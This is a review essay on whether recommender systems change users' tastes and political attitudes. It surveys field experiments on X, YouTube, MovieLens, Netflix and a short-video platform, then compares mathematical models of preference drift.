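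Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged.

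The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and participants who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. Together they are stronger evidence, because the two experiments had different participants and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

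Some of the measured effects were temporary. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling about 5 points angrier (out of 100) when they saw more hostile posts and about 5 points less angry when they saw fewer. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions. The change in warmth was still present in that survey, but the survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted another month.

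Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings toward the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues did not. One likely reason is that a chronological feed can also be full of hostile posts. Switching feeds also changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. The extension used by Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, the part of the feed most likely to affect those feelings. It reduced exposure to them by 91 percent, a much larger change than most users would get by choosing a different tab.

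In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues extended this method to six months and three platforms, which gives some idea of whether small effects build up. During and after the 2024 US election, they assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the normal rankings or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, one of these also moved toxic posts down, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

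That is no larger than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The comparison is loose, because the rankings were different, one experiment measured warmth toward the opposing party while the other measured a gap, and the extension used in the longer experiment did not work on phones. Still, if the effect had built up day by day, we would expect a larger change after several months. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had levelled off by their last survey.

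### More news on YouTube

In the mock-YouTube experiments, slanted recommendations changed what people watched more than what they thought. Yu, Haroon and colleagues found something similar on the real site in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024). Their browser extension played news videos in a background tab every ten minutes while the user's browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. The user did not watch these videos, but YouTube added them to the user's history and began to recommend more news.

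The experiment lasted four weeks, with the extension playing videos in the second and third. The analysis covered 1,188 frequent YouTube users, of whom 430 had the background videos and 336 were a control group. The other 422 saw a banner reminding them of the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. In the group with background videos, the average news share changed as follows:

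| | Week 1 (before) | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

A week after the extension stopped, news still made up about twice as large a share of these users' viewing as at the start, but YouTube was also still recommending more than twice as much of it. The news share of what they watched was 0.57 times the news share of what YouTube recommended in the first week, and 0.46 times in the last. Relative to how much news they were offered, people chose it no more often than before, which suggests that YouTube's estimate of their tastes had changed but their tastes had not. For most participants, the last week fell around Christmas or New Year, when people may watch less news anyway, so a small change in taste could have gone unnoticed.

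Yu and colleagues also surveyed people at the end of the third week about their political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs, polarization and support for democratic norms. People who had watched more news did not differ detectably on any of these. This is weaker evidence than a null result in the other experiments, because the researchers tested whether answers varied with how much news each person had watched, which people partly decide for themselves, rather than simply comparing the randomly assigned groups. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that two weeks is a short time for news to change anyone's politics.

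### Political opinions and what people want to see

Most of these researchers chose their survey questions because they were worried about elections and democracy. Political attitudes are an indirect measure for judging a recommender by its users' own preferences. A user can lose faith in Zelensky and still want the same mix of football, jokes and news, or get sick of political posts without changing her mind about any policy. We therefore can't infer from the lack of effects on attitudes at Meta and on YouTube that people's tastes in content stayed the same, or from the shift in attitudes on X that their tastes changed.

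Some of the opinions, such as whether prosecutors are treating Trump fairly, are also closer to beliefs than to preferences. A change in priorities is more likely to reflect a change in values, but a user who ranks crime higher may only have read that there is more of it.

Data on platform use are more relevant here, but they have the usual problems of engagement measures. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 82 percent of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment found no difference in wellbeing. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings increased time spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, while users reported slightly less positive experiences across the platforms.

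A more direct test would show both groups the same posts before and after the experiment and ask which ones they would like to see more of. Milli and colleagues asked a similar question about individual tweets, but only once, so they could not measure change. Researchers could also stop paying people to stay on a feed and see which one they choose. If seven weeks on the algorithmic feed made people more likely to choose it, that would be a shift in what they want from a feed, or at least in what they are used to.

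## Evidence from what people watch and buy

Suppose a streaming service recommends Korean dramas to Nadia for a month, and half a year later she still watches two a week. She may have acquired a taste for them, as mathematical models of drifting taste would suggest, or she may only have learned which series are good. Or she may not have changed at all, and the service keeps putting Korean dramas at the top of her screen because it recorded her watching them for a month, much as people on X kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed.

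Her viewing history fits all three explanations. Offering her the same menu before and after the month would show whether she had changed or only the service had. If she had changed, researchers could check whether series she already knew well had become more attractive to her, which a new taste should cause but new information shouldn't. In practice, researchers have mostly tested one explanation at a time.

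### What people learn from a recommendation

The website MovieLens recommends films but doesn't sell or stream them, so it has no commercial reason to push one film over another. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) describe a six-month experiment on the site with about 1,000 users. They wanted to separate two effects of a recommendation, bringing a film to the user's attention (exposure) and informing her that she would probably like it (information).

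For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into blocks of three with nearly equal predictions. They randomly put one film from each block into each of three sets. The site could recommend films only from the first set. A regular survey showed users the titles and posters of films from the first and second sets. If users hadn't seen a film, the survey asked what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. Films in the second set therefore got exposure without a recommendation, and films in the third set got neither.

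These are the shares of films that users watched, for blocks in which the experiment showed them at least one film:

| Set | Counting every new rating | Counting only viewings that the surveys or dates support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The last column is more reliable, because a user who is shown a film in the survey may rate it from memory, years after watching it. In that column, exposure adds 0.2 percentage points and recommendation adds another 1.8. When the researchers compared only films they had randomly drawn for the survey from similar shortlists, recommendation added 1.2 points. In both comparisons, recommendation roughly doubled the chance that users would watch a film the survey had shown them.

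The extra effect may have come from information that the recommendations gave users. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about 3 points less likely to watch the films they were least sure about than those they were most sure about. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while the survey had no such effect. On average, though, recommendations did not detectably change what users expected of a film or how sure they were. They did so only when users had been very unsure to begin with, and even then the expected rating moved about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

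Belief changes this small would raise viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to the researchers' estimates of how beliefs relate to viewing. The true changes may be larger, because people who have watched a film can no longer say what they expect of it, so the most persuasive recommendations drop out of the data. But recommended films also got more exposure than the survey gave. They appeared in the top row of the home page, where users look for something to watch and can click through to the details, whereas the survey showed a poster that users couldn't click on. Some of the measured information effect may therefore come from users seeing a film while choosing what to watch.

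*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) still concludes, in the abstract of a revised version, that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. This is plausible, but the experiment is stronger evidence that recommendations increase viewing than that they work by informing people.

Information can also have lasting effects. Aridor and colleagues found signs that watching a film made users more certain about similar films, which makes them more likely to watch those. Merely seeing a recommendation had no such effect. If Nadia enjoys a recommended Korean drama, she has learned something about dozens of others, and she may watch them for years without any change in her taste.

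She may also have learned something about her own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people as working out what they like from what they have consumed. In the model, people learn their preferences if their experience is varied enough, but may not if the same features always appear together. If every Korean drama that Nadia sees is also a romance, for example, she can't tell whether she likes Korean dramas or romances. A recommender could therefore help her discover her tastes, or leave her with a mistaken idea of them, without altering them. Either would change her behaviour. The MovieLens experiment can't separate such discoveries from new tastes, because its questions were about particular films, not about what people had come to value in films.

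### A reminder to go to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under half a minute long, telling viewers it was late and time for bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed the campaign, which the platform had set up as a randomized experiment, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). For about a week, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

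Users with the boost spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. Only 18 percent of them received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on people who saw one because of the boost must have been much larger. The researchers estimated it at 93 percent of average late-night use. That average includes people who never open the app at night, so the increase relative to these users' own habits was probably smaller, but it is still very large for one short video.

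The increase also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference became undetectable. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign changed the recommender rather than the users. On their account, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it collected too little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them more. When these users responded well, the system updated its estimates and began to recommend related videos, which kept them on the app longer. All of this could have happened without any change in their tastes.

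The changes in the feeds fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of the recommendations was 3.9 percent larger than in the control group. The share was 2.5 percent larger for anime and 0.6 percent larger for celebrity entertainment, but 2.4 percent smaller for books. These are relative changes, so games rose only from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of the feed. The categories that gained were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of celebrity fans.

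An advertisement might have a similar effect, if the reminders made people keener on celebrities and the system merely followed. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

share of videos played = share of videos recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate measures how readily users watch what the system offers them from a category. It rose for almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, the rate should have risen most for categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

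Users might also have come to like the whole app more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. They point out that viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not increase. But the late-night effect lasted longer than the effect on total use, as we would expect if some people had got into the habit of staying up. The algorithm could also explain this, since it takes the time of day into account and may have learned what keeps people watching at 2 a.m. The change in the feeds is ambiguous too, because people who stay up later may see more games and fewer books just due to the hour.

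The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief intervention can have lasting effects on viewing, and fair evidence that an updated recommender largely caused them. A lasting effect alone does not prove that the users changed. The platform could have tested the recommender's role more directly by preventing it from learning from the campaign for a random half of the users who got the boost. If their viewing had returned to normal while the others kept watching more, that would have shown that the recommender was responsible.

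### Freezing the recommender at Netflix

Netflix periodically freezes its recommender for some subscribers to measure how much its updates improve the service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on one such experiment, which ran for 60 days in early 2025 with 8.56 million subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every update Netflix released during the experiment.

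The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles each user played by 1.2 percent. They also moved viewing away from the most popular 5 percent of titles, mostly toward moderately popular ones. The less popular half of the catalogue gained very little. To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share of all plays and added up the squares. This index is 0.5 if two titles split all plays equally, and 0.1 if ten do. The index fell by 1.2 percent for plays and 5.7 percent for recommendations, so viewing spread out much less than recommendations did.

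The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, offer an explanation that doesn't require users' tastes to change. A recommender has plenty of data about hits, so it recommends them when it can't predict well what a user wants. A better recommender needs less data to predict that someone would prefer a lesser-known film. The results on quality fit this explanation reasonably well. Users gave 0.57 percent more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter). Both measures fell slightly as a share of all titles played, perhaps because the updates got people to try titles they were less sure to enjoy.

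But people's tastes might also have broadened over the two months. The experiment can't distinguish this from better matching, because the two groups had different recommenders the whole time. Netflix could test for it by giving both groups the same recommender afterwards and checking whether their viewing still differed. The concentration of all viewing is also a poor measure of how varied any one person's viewing is. If recommendations pushed each user into a different narrow niche, viewing as a whole would look more diverse while each person's viewing became less so. The rise in the number of different titles each user watched suggests that this didn't happen here, although someone can watch more titles of the same kind.

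About 80 percent of viewing on Netflix comes through recommendations, which may make a 0.37 percent increase seem tiny, but the 80 percent doesn't measure how much viewing the recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but who might have searched for a hat anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) use a model of viewers' choices to estimate that engagement would fall by 12 percent if Netflix replaced its recommender with one based on popularity, and by 4 percent if it used matrix factorization, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. A popularity-based system still recommends things, so the 12 percent measures the value of personalization rather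 than the value of having recommendations at all.

### Bots that copy YouTube users

While the Netflix experiment held the recommender fixed for some people, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) held the user fixed in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used bots, automated accounts that watch videos according to a rule and have no tastes that a recommender could change.

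The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 93 came from heavy consumers of far-right news and the rest from people who mostly watched centrist news. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube would have the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The difference between the first bot and the other three estimates what the user's choices added to the recommendations.

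On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the user's own choices. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. Another experiment, with far-left viewers, had similar results. These findings are for desktop computers after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

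Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how fast YouTube adapts when a user changes. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right recommendations mostly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage adapted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. This lag may help explain why YouTube was still recommending extra news to people a week after the browser extension of Yu and colleagues had stopped playing it. Recommendations can reflect an old interest, or one the user never had, for quite a while.

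The researchers conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. This is reasonable if "preferences" means what users wanted when they arrived at each video, but it leaves open where those preferences came from. The real users chose videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, and many had probably used the site for years. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the user's own contribution.

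Bots that pick videos at random also choose differently from people. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A random bot will pick one of them only a tenth of the time, while a viewer who is keen on far-right videos may click on one every time. The bot's viewing would look moderate, even though the recommender had supplied the videos that viewer wanted.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India that replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts for some of 8 million users. This reduced their exposure to toxic posts by 27 percent and their use of the platform by 35 percent. The result came mainly from users who had been more interested in toxic content. They spent less time on the platform and looked for posts that the feed no longer showed them, and a survey suggests that the most affected users moved to other apps.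 Their interest in such posts evidently continued after the algorithm stopped supplying them. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm had helped to create that interest, because everyone had used the ranked feed before.

### Twenty years of book ratings

If recommenders shape tastes over many years, an experiment of a few months will miss most of the effect. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) therefore uses ratings that people gave books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018. It tests a theory that companies make it harder for users to change their preferences because predictable users are more profitable.

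Rystrøm's study uses *Barrier-to-Exit*, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed to capture how much effort a user needs to show a system that her preferences have changed. Suppose a reader loses interest in thrillers. For each period, Rystrøm calculates the reader's thriller score by adding up her ratings, giving more weight to books that fit the thriller category well. Her normal range is the average of her recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. If her score goes from above this range to below it, she counts as having changed her preferences, and the barrier is the sum of her scores in between. Scores of 8, 6 and 4 would give a barrier of 18, and a single score of 6 would give a barrier of 6.

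After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8 percent a year, or 43 percent over the twenty years. The trend is statistically very clear, but Rystrøm acknowledges that it is no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Amazon's recommender relies on purchases and browsing as well as ratings, and there are few observations from the early years. The measure also covers only users who have many ratings and whose preferences changed, about 50,000 of some 15 million.

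A more basic problem is that the data do not include any recommendations. The reader's barrier may be high because Amazon kept showing her thrillers, because she lost interest gradually, or because she gave the last few thrillers five stars instead of four. The data also have no comparison group of similar readers without the recommender, so anything else that changed in twenty years of bookselling and reviewing could have produced the trend. And if Amazon's recommendations completely prevented someone from changing, that person would have no measured barrier and would not appear in the analysis. The growth in Barrier-to-Exit is therefore weak evidence that the recommender made preferences harder to change.

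Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, studied 44,794 users of the music service Deezer from 2018 to 2020, and measured how much each month's listening differed from the previous six months'. It differed more when people travelled farther from home, and their listening tended to shift toward the music popular at their destination. Listening also changed more in South Africa, which had a strict lockdown in March 2020, than in Australia, where the rules were looser. Someone who looked only at the listening data might have attributed these changes to Deezer's recommender.

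Kim and colleagues found that people tended to keep listening to music they had discovered while travelling, and describe this as a lasting effect on taste. But the recommender may have contributed. If a Londoner plays samba in Rio, Deezer may then recommend samba when she gets home. The service's logs record whether each song came from an algorithm, an editor's playlist or the user's own collection, so researchers could check whether she still plays samba when nobody recommends it. If she does, she may have acquired a taste for it in Rio, or she may always have been likely to enjoy samba but had never heard much of it.

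## Mathematical models of tastes that respond to recommendations

Suppose the Londoner really did acquire a taste for samba in Rio. Deezer's recommender estimates from her plays that she likes it, and suggests more. If hearing more samba strengthens her taste, she will play it more often, the estimate will rise, and the next suggestions will contain even more samba. This *feedback loop* has four steps. The system estimates a taste, it recommends items that match the estimate, the taste moves in response, and the system estimates again. The taste can drift a long way even though nobody designed the system to move it, and even if the system never plans more than one step ahead. (Systems that learn to exploit such dynamics raise further problems.)

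Researchers can use a mathematical model to run this loop for thousands of rounds and directly observe users' tastes, which no log records. But they have to assume how tastes respond to recommendations, and most of the results depend on that assumption.

### A taste that turns toward what it likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste as an arrow of length 1, and each item as another such arrow. How much the user likes an item depends only on the angle between the two. Her rating is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If p_t is the taste at time t and q_t is the item, the rating is p_t·q_t, the cosine of the angle. After the user consumes the item, her taste becomes

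p_t + η(p_t·q_t)q_t, rescaled to length 1

where η (eta) is the step size. If she likes the item, the rating is positive and her taste turns toward the item. If she dislikes it, the rating is negative and her taste turns away.

Suppose her taste is 30 degrees from a samba track, the system keeps recommending that track, and η is 0.5. Her taste has a component of 0.87 along the track and 0.50 perpendicular to it. The update adds half of 0.87 to the first component, which makes 1.30, and leaves the second unchanged. The angle shrinks to 21 degrees. The next step takes it to 14 degrees, and after ten steps it is about half a degree, because each step divides the tangent of the angle by 1.5. Her rating of the track rises from 0.87 to 0.93, then 0.97, and approaches 1. If she had started 150 degrees from the track, and so disliked it, her taste would have moved further away, to 159 degrees and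 then 166.

A recommender can therefore get excellent ratings with very little information about the user. She initially rates an item 80 degrees from her taste at only 0.17, but after ten repetitions she rates it above 0.99. Her ratings of this item fall short of 1 by a total of about 3.4, however long the recommendations continue, compared with about 0.26 for the item at 30 degrees. Over a thousand recommendations, the average rating is 0.997 for the poor choice and nearly 1 for the good one. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall, which they call regret, stays below a fixed limit for any item on the side the user likes. The ratings alone hardly show whether the recommendations matched her original taste or changed it.

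The update rule comes from models of opinion polarization, in which everyone sees the same content and the population splits into two opposite camps. When recommendations are personalized, each user's taste instead moves toward the item she is shown. If there are fewer items than users, everyone near a given item ends up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of local variety "mode collapse".

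### Holding a taste still

Dean and Morgenstern then change the recommender's goal to keeping the user's taste close to where it started. Repeating the item closest to her initial taste fails unless the match is perfect. If that item is 30 degrees away, her taste ends up 30 degrees from where it began and stays there.

A random mix can do better. Suppose one item lies 30 degrees to the left of her taste and another 30 degrees to the right, and the system picks each half the time. Each item pulls her taste toward itself, and the pulls roughly cancel. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with a suitable mix, her taste very probably stays near its starting point and the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time. They assume that η shrinks over time, so that she becomes less impressionable. With a constant η, her taste would keep fluctuating.

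The items must also be close enough to her taste. If they were 60 degrees to either side, the mix would push her away from it. Once the left-hand item had pulled her more than 30 degrees to the left, the right-hand one would be more than 90 degrees away, so she would dislike it and each showing of it would push her further left. In general, the initial taste must be the direction with the highest average squared rating for the items in the mix (the leading eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ).

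This policy depends on the user's initial taste, but the system can only estimate that taste by recommending things, which changes it. Dean and Morgenstern show that the initial taste can in principle be recovered from ratings of sufficiently varied items, but they leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work. Their model also has no natural shift, because only recommendations change the user's taste. Real tastes also change for other reasons, so a policy that held someone's taste at its starting point could prevent changes that would have happened without it.

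Dean and Morgenstern did not fit the update rule to data on real users. They assumed, rather than found, that people turn away from recommended items they dislike. The rule is mathematically convenient because it has the same form as Oja's method, a well-studied algorithm for finding the main direction in a stream of data. Most of the proof about random mixes comes from a known theorem about that algorithm.

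### Interest that runs away

In the previous model, a taste can only change direction, so at most it can end up pointing straight at an item. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) instead give each item its own interest level, μ, which can rise or fall without limit. In their simulation, the user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50 percent when μ is 0 and 73 percent when it is 1. A click changes μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ.

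If δ is 0.01, an interest level of 1 rises by about 0.005 on average each time the item appears, because the user clicks more often than not. An interest level of −1 falls by the same amount. Interest therefore tends to move away from zero in both directions, and small early differences grow.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is strong if the interests move away and never return, and weak if they may return but keep straying farther. Roughly, weak degeneracy occurs if interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step be limited in size and that extreme interests drift outward on average by at least some fixed amount.

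Weak degeneracy is such a mild condition that meeting it is little cause for concern. The simulation drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items, a click lowered the user's interest, as if they had tired of the item. Interest in those items tends to return to zero, but it still counts as weakly degenerate because, over infinite time, a very unlikely run of chance outcomes will eventually push it past any level.

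When a user's interests in items drift without limit, the recommender policy affects how fast they do so. In a simulation with 100 items, five shown at a time, random recommendations moved interests most slowly. A system given the user's exact interests, which showed her five favourites, moved them faster than two standard algorithms that learned from clicks. Adding a little noise to this system sped up the drift, because it then sometimes showed items whose appeal grew even faster. Adding more noise slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items, so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

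Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that nobody's interest in one kind of content grows without limit. They are right, and beyond a certain point the growth also has little practical meaning. At μ = 5 the user already clicks 99.3 percent of the time, so further growth barely changes her behaviour, even though the measure of degeneracy keeps rising. However, Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also apply to a bounded scale, where degenerate interests approach one end. The result depends mainly on the assumption that clicking makes people more interested. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we typically don't know how real interests change, and that nobody observes them directly.

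### Familiarity, surprise and adaptation

Curmei and colleagues try to build better models by starting from psychology. They turn three known effects into equations and simulate each under different recommenders.

The first is *mere exposure*, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the model, each recommendation moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way toward the item, whether or not she likes it. Dean and Morgenstern assume the reverse for disliked items. The user who started 150 degrees from the samba track rated it −0.87. If each exposure moves her taste a tenth of the way toward the track, she will rate it −0.68 after one exposure, about 0 after six, and 0.35 after ten.

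The second effect is *operant conditioning*, in which people repeat whatever has rewarded them. The user compares each item with what recent recommendations have led her to expect. A pleasant surprise moves her taste toward the item, and a disappointment moves it toward the item's opposite. If the system always shows her current favourite, her interest climbs until her expectations catch up. Then one slightly disappointing item lowers her interest, which makes the next item disappointing too. This continues until she has almost no interest left. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, the cycle starts again.

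The third effect is *hedonic adaptation*, in which people get used to changes and return to their usual level of happiness. In the model, the user's taste is pulled back toward a fixed baseline regardless of what the system recommends. When combined with either of the other effects, this pull limits how far her taste can shift.

Mere exposure has the most direct support. Curmei and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies, although many experiments in this literature used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters for people who couldn't read them. In a more relevant experiment, people saw pictures of made-up products, and their rating of a product's proportions rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each exposure. Ratings cannot keep rising at that rate, since thirty exposures would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. The increase was also much smaller, at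 0.03 points, when the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

The experiments on adaptation measured how quickly people tire of something. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days. These results show that people get used to a single song or sticker, but not that people have a fixed baseline taste in music that they return to regardless of what they hear.

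Most of the evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals and concerns behaviour rather than preferences. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to preferences is an extra assumption, and that they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles in their simulation. They did not test any of the three models on data from a real recommender. All three models also treat seeing an item as the same as consuming it. This keeps the equations simple, but someone who scrolls past a video has seen it without consuming it.

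In one simulation, Curmei and colleagues compared two recommendation rules. The first is a standard rule that picks items with probabilities based on their predicted ratings, which gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety if tastes are fixed. The second recommends only items that lie in the direction in which the user's taste has just been moving. With mere-exposure users, the second rule beat the first on both engagement and variety because it pushed users through a succession of tastes. A platform that looked only at those two measures would count this as an improvement, without seeing that it came from shifting users' tastes.

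### Learning to like it, then tiring of it

Mere exposure can increase enjoyment at first, and boredom can reduce it later. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, published a model of this in 2026. He explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that listeners need several encounters with an unfamiliar style before they appreciate it, but too many make it stale. Enjoyment therefore follows an inverted U as familiarity grows.

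Suppose a listener's enjoyment of any musical style is 3 out of 10 when it is new to her, 8 once she knows it, and 4 after she has heard far too much of it. Her recommender has played indie rock until her enjoyment of it has fallen to 4. It tries hip-hop for a week, records a 3, and goes back to indie rock. The system predicted both scores correctly, but it keeps her at 4, even though a few months of hip-hop would have brought her to 8 and given her a break from indie rock.

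Knight describes two ways this can happen. A system may correctly model how familiarity works but plan only a few weeks ahead, while tastes take years to develop. Or it may wrongly treat engagement as a fixed quality of the music and ignore the effect of its own past recommendations. In the second case, the system can settle into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the proofs show such a system eventually stops exploring.

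Moderate errors in the system's predictions can then make listeners better off. They expose people to unfamiliar music they may come to like, and give them a break from overplayed music so that they may enjoy it again. Very large errors do harm because the recommendations no longer reflect what people like. Knight confirmed this pattern in 1,000 simulated trials. Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise speeds up degeneracy, which is compatible with Knight's result because they measured how far interests moved, while Knight measures how much listeners enjoy themselves over time.

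The inverted U is plausible, and Knight cites psychological research in which pleasure peaks at intermediate levels of novelty. The timescale is much more speculative. Dolan notes that the study had no human participants, and a proper test would take years. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. But its sales could have grown because younger listeners replaced older ones, without many individuals learning to like it.

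### What repeating an item would do

These models give very different answers to a simple question: what happens if a recommender keeps showing someone the same kind of item?

| Assumed response | If she likes it at first | If she dislikes it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Turning toward liked items (Dean and Morgenstern) | Likes it more, up to a limit | Dislikes it more, up to a limit |
| Clicks raise interest (Jiang and colleagues) | Usually likes it more and more | Usually likes it less and less |
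| Mere exposure (Curmei and colleagues) | Likes it more, up to a limit | Comes to like it |
| Operant conditioning (Curmei and colleagues) | Interest rises, collapses and recovers | Depends on what she expected |
| Hedonic adaptation (Curmei and colleagues) | Returns to her baseline | Returns to her baseline |
| Appreciation, then boredom (Knight) | Tires of it eventually | May learn to like it, then tires of it |

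A platform could test these predictions by picking a few kinds of content that each user dislikes, showing that content at randomly chosen rates, and asking the user to rate it weeks later. In the closest experiment so far, two weeks of extra news on YouTube did not make people choose news more readily, which is evidence against a strong and rapid mere-exposure effect.

Responses may also vary between people, or the same person may respond differently to jokes and to politics. Researchers can try to learn these responses from data instead of assuming them, but a model that fits past clicks well may still be wrong about how a new recommender would affect people's tastes.

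### The diversity paradox

Other simulations leave out tastes and measure how the feedback loop affects consumption. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that recommendations made each shopper's purchases more varied but concentrated overall purchases on a few popular products. Researchers call this combination the *diversity paradox*. It can happen when shoppers all add the same products. If a thousand people who each bought different things all start buying coffee as well, each person's basket becomes more varied, but coffee makes up a large share of total sales.

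The same group revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and simulated two years of choices with each of eight recommenders, retrained every month. An adoption rate, from 0 to 1, set how often users picked from the recommendations. Otherwise, users chose from a mix of generally popular items, items they had consumed before, and random new ones.

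At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more varied consumption, and many of the recommenders on Amazon showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Total purchases on Amazon became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. But each user's diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, so Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

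That conclusion seems too strong. The simulated adoption rates include zero, at which users ignore the recommendations, so a decline at every rate cannot be entirely due to the recommender. It may come from the rule for users' own choices, which favours popular and familiar items. The effect of recommendations is the difference between users who follow them and users who don't, and in that comparison recommendations mostly increased individual diversity.

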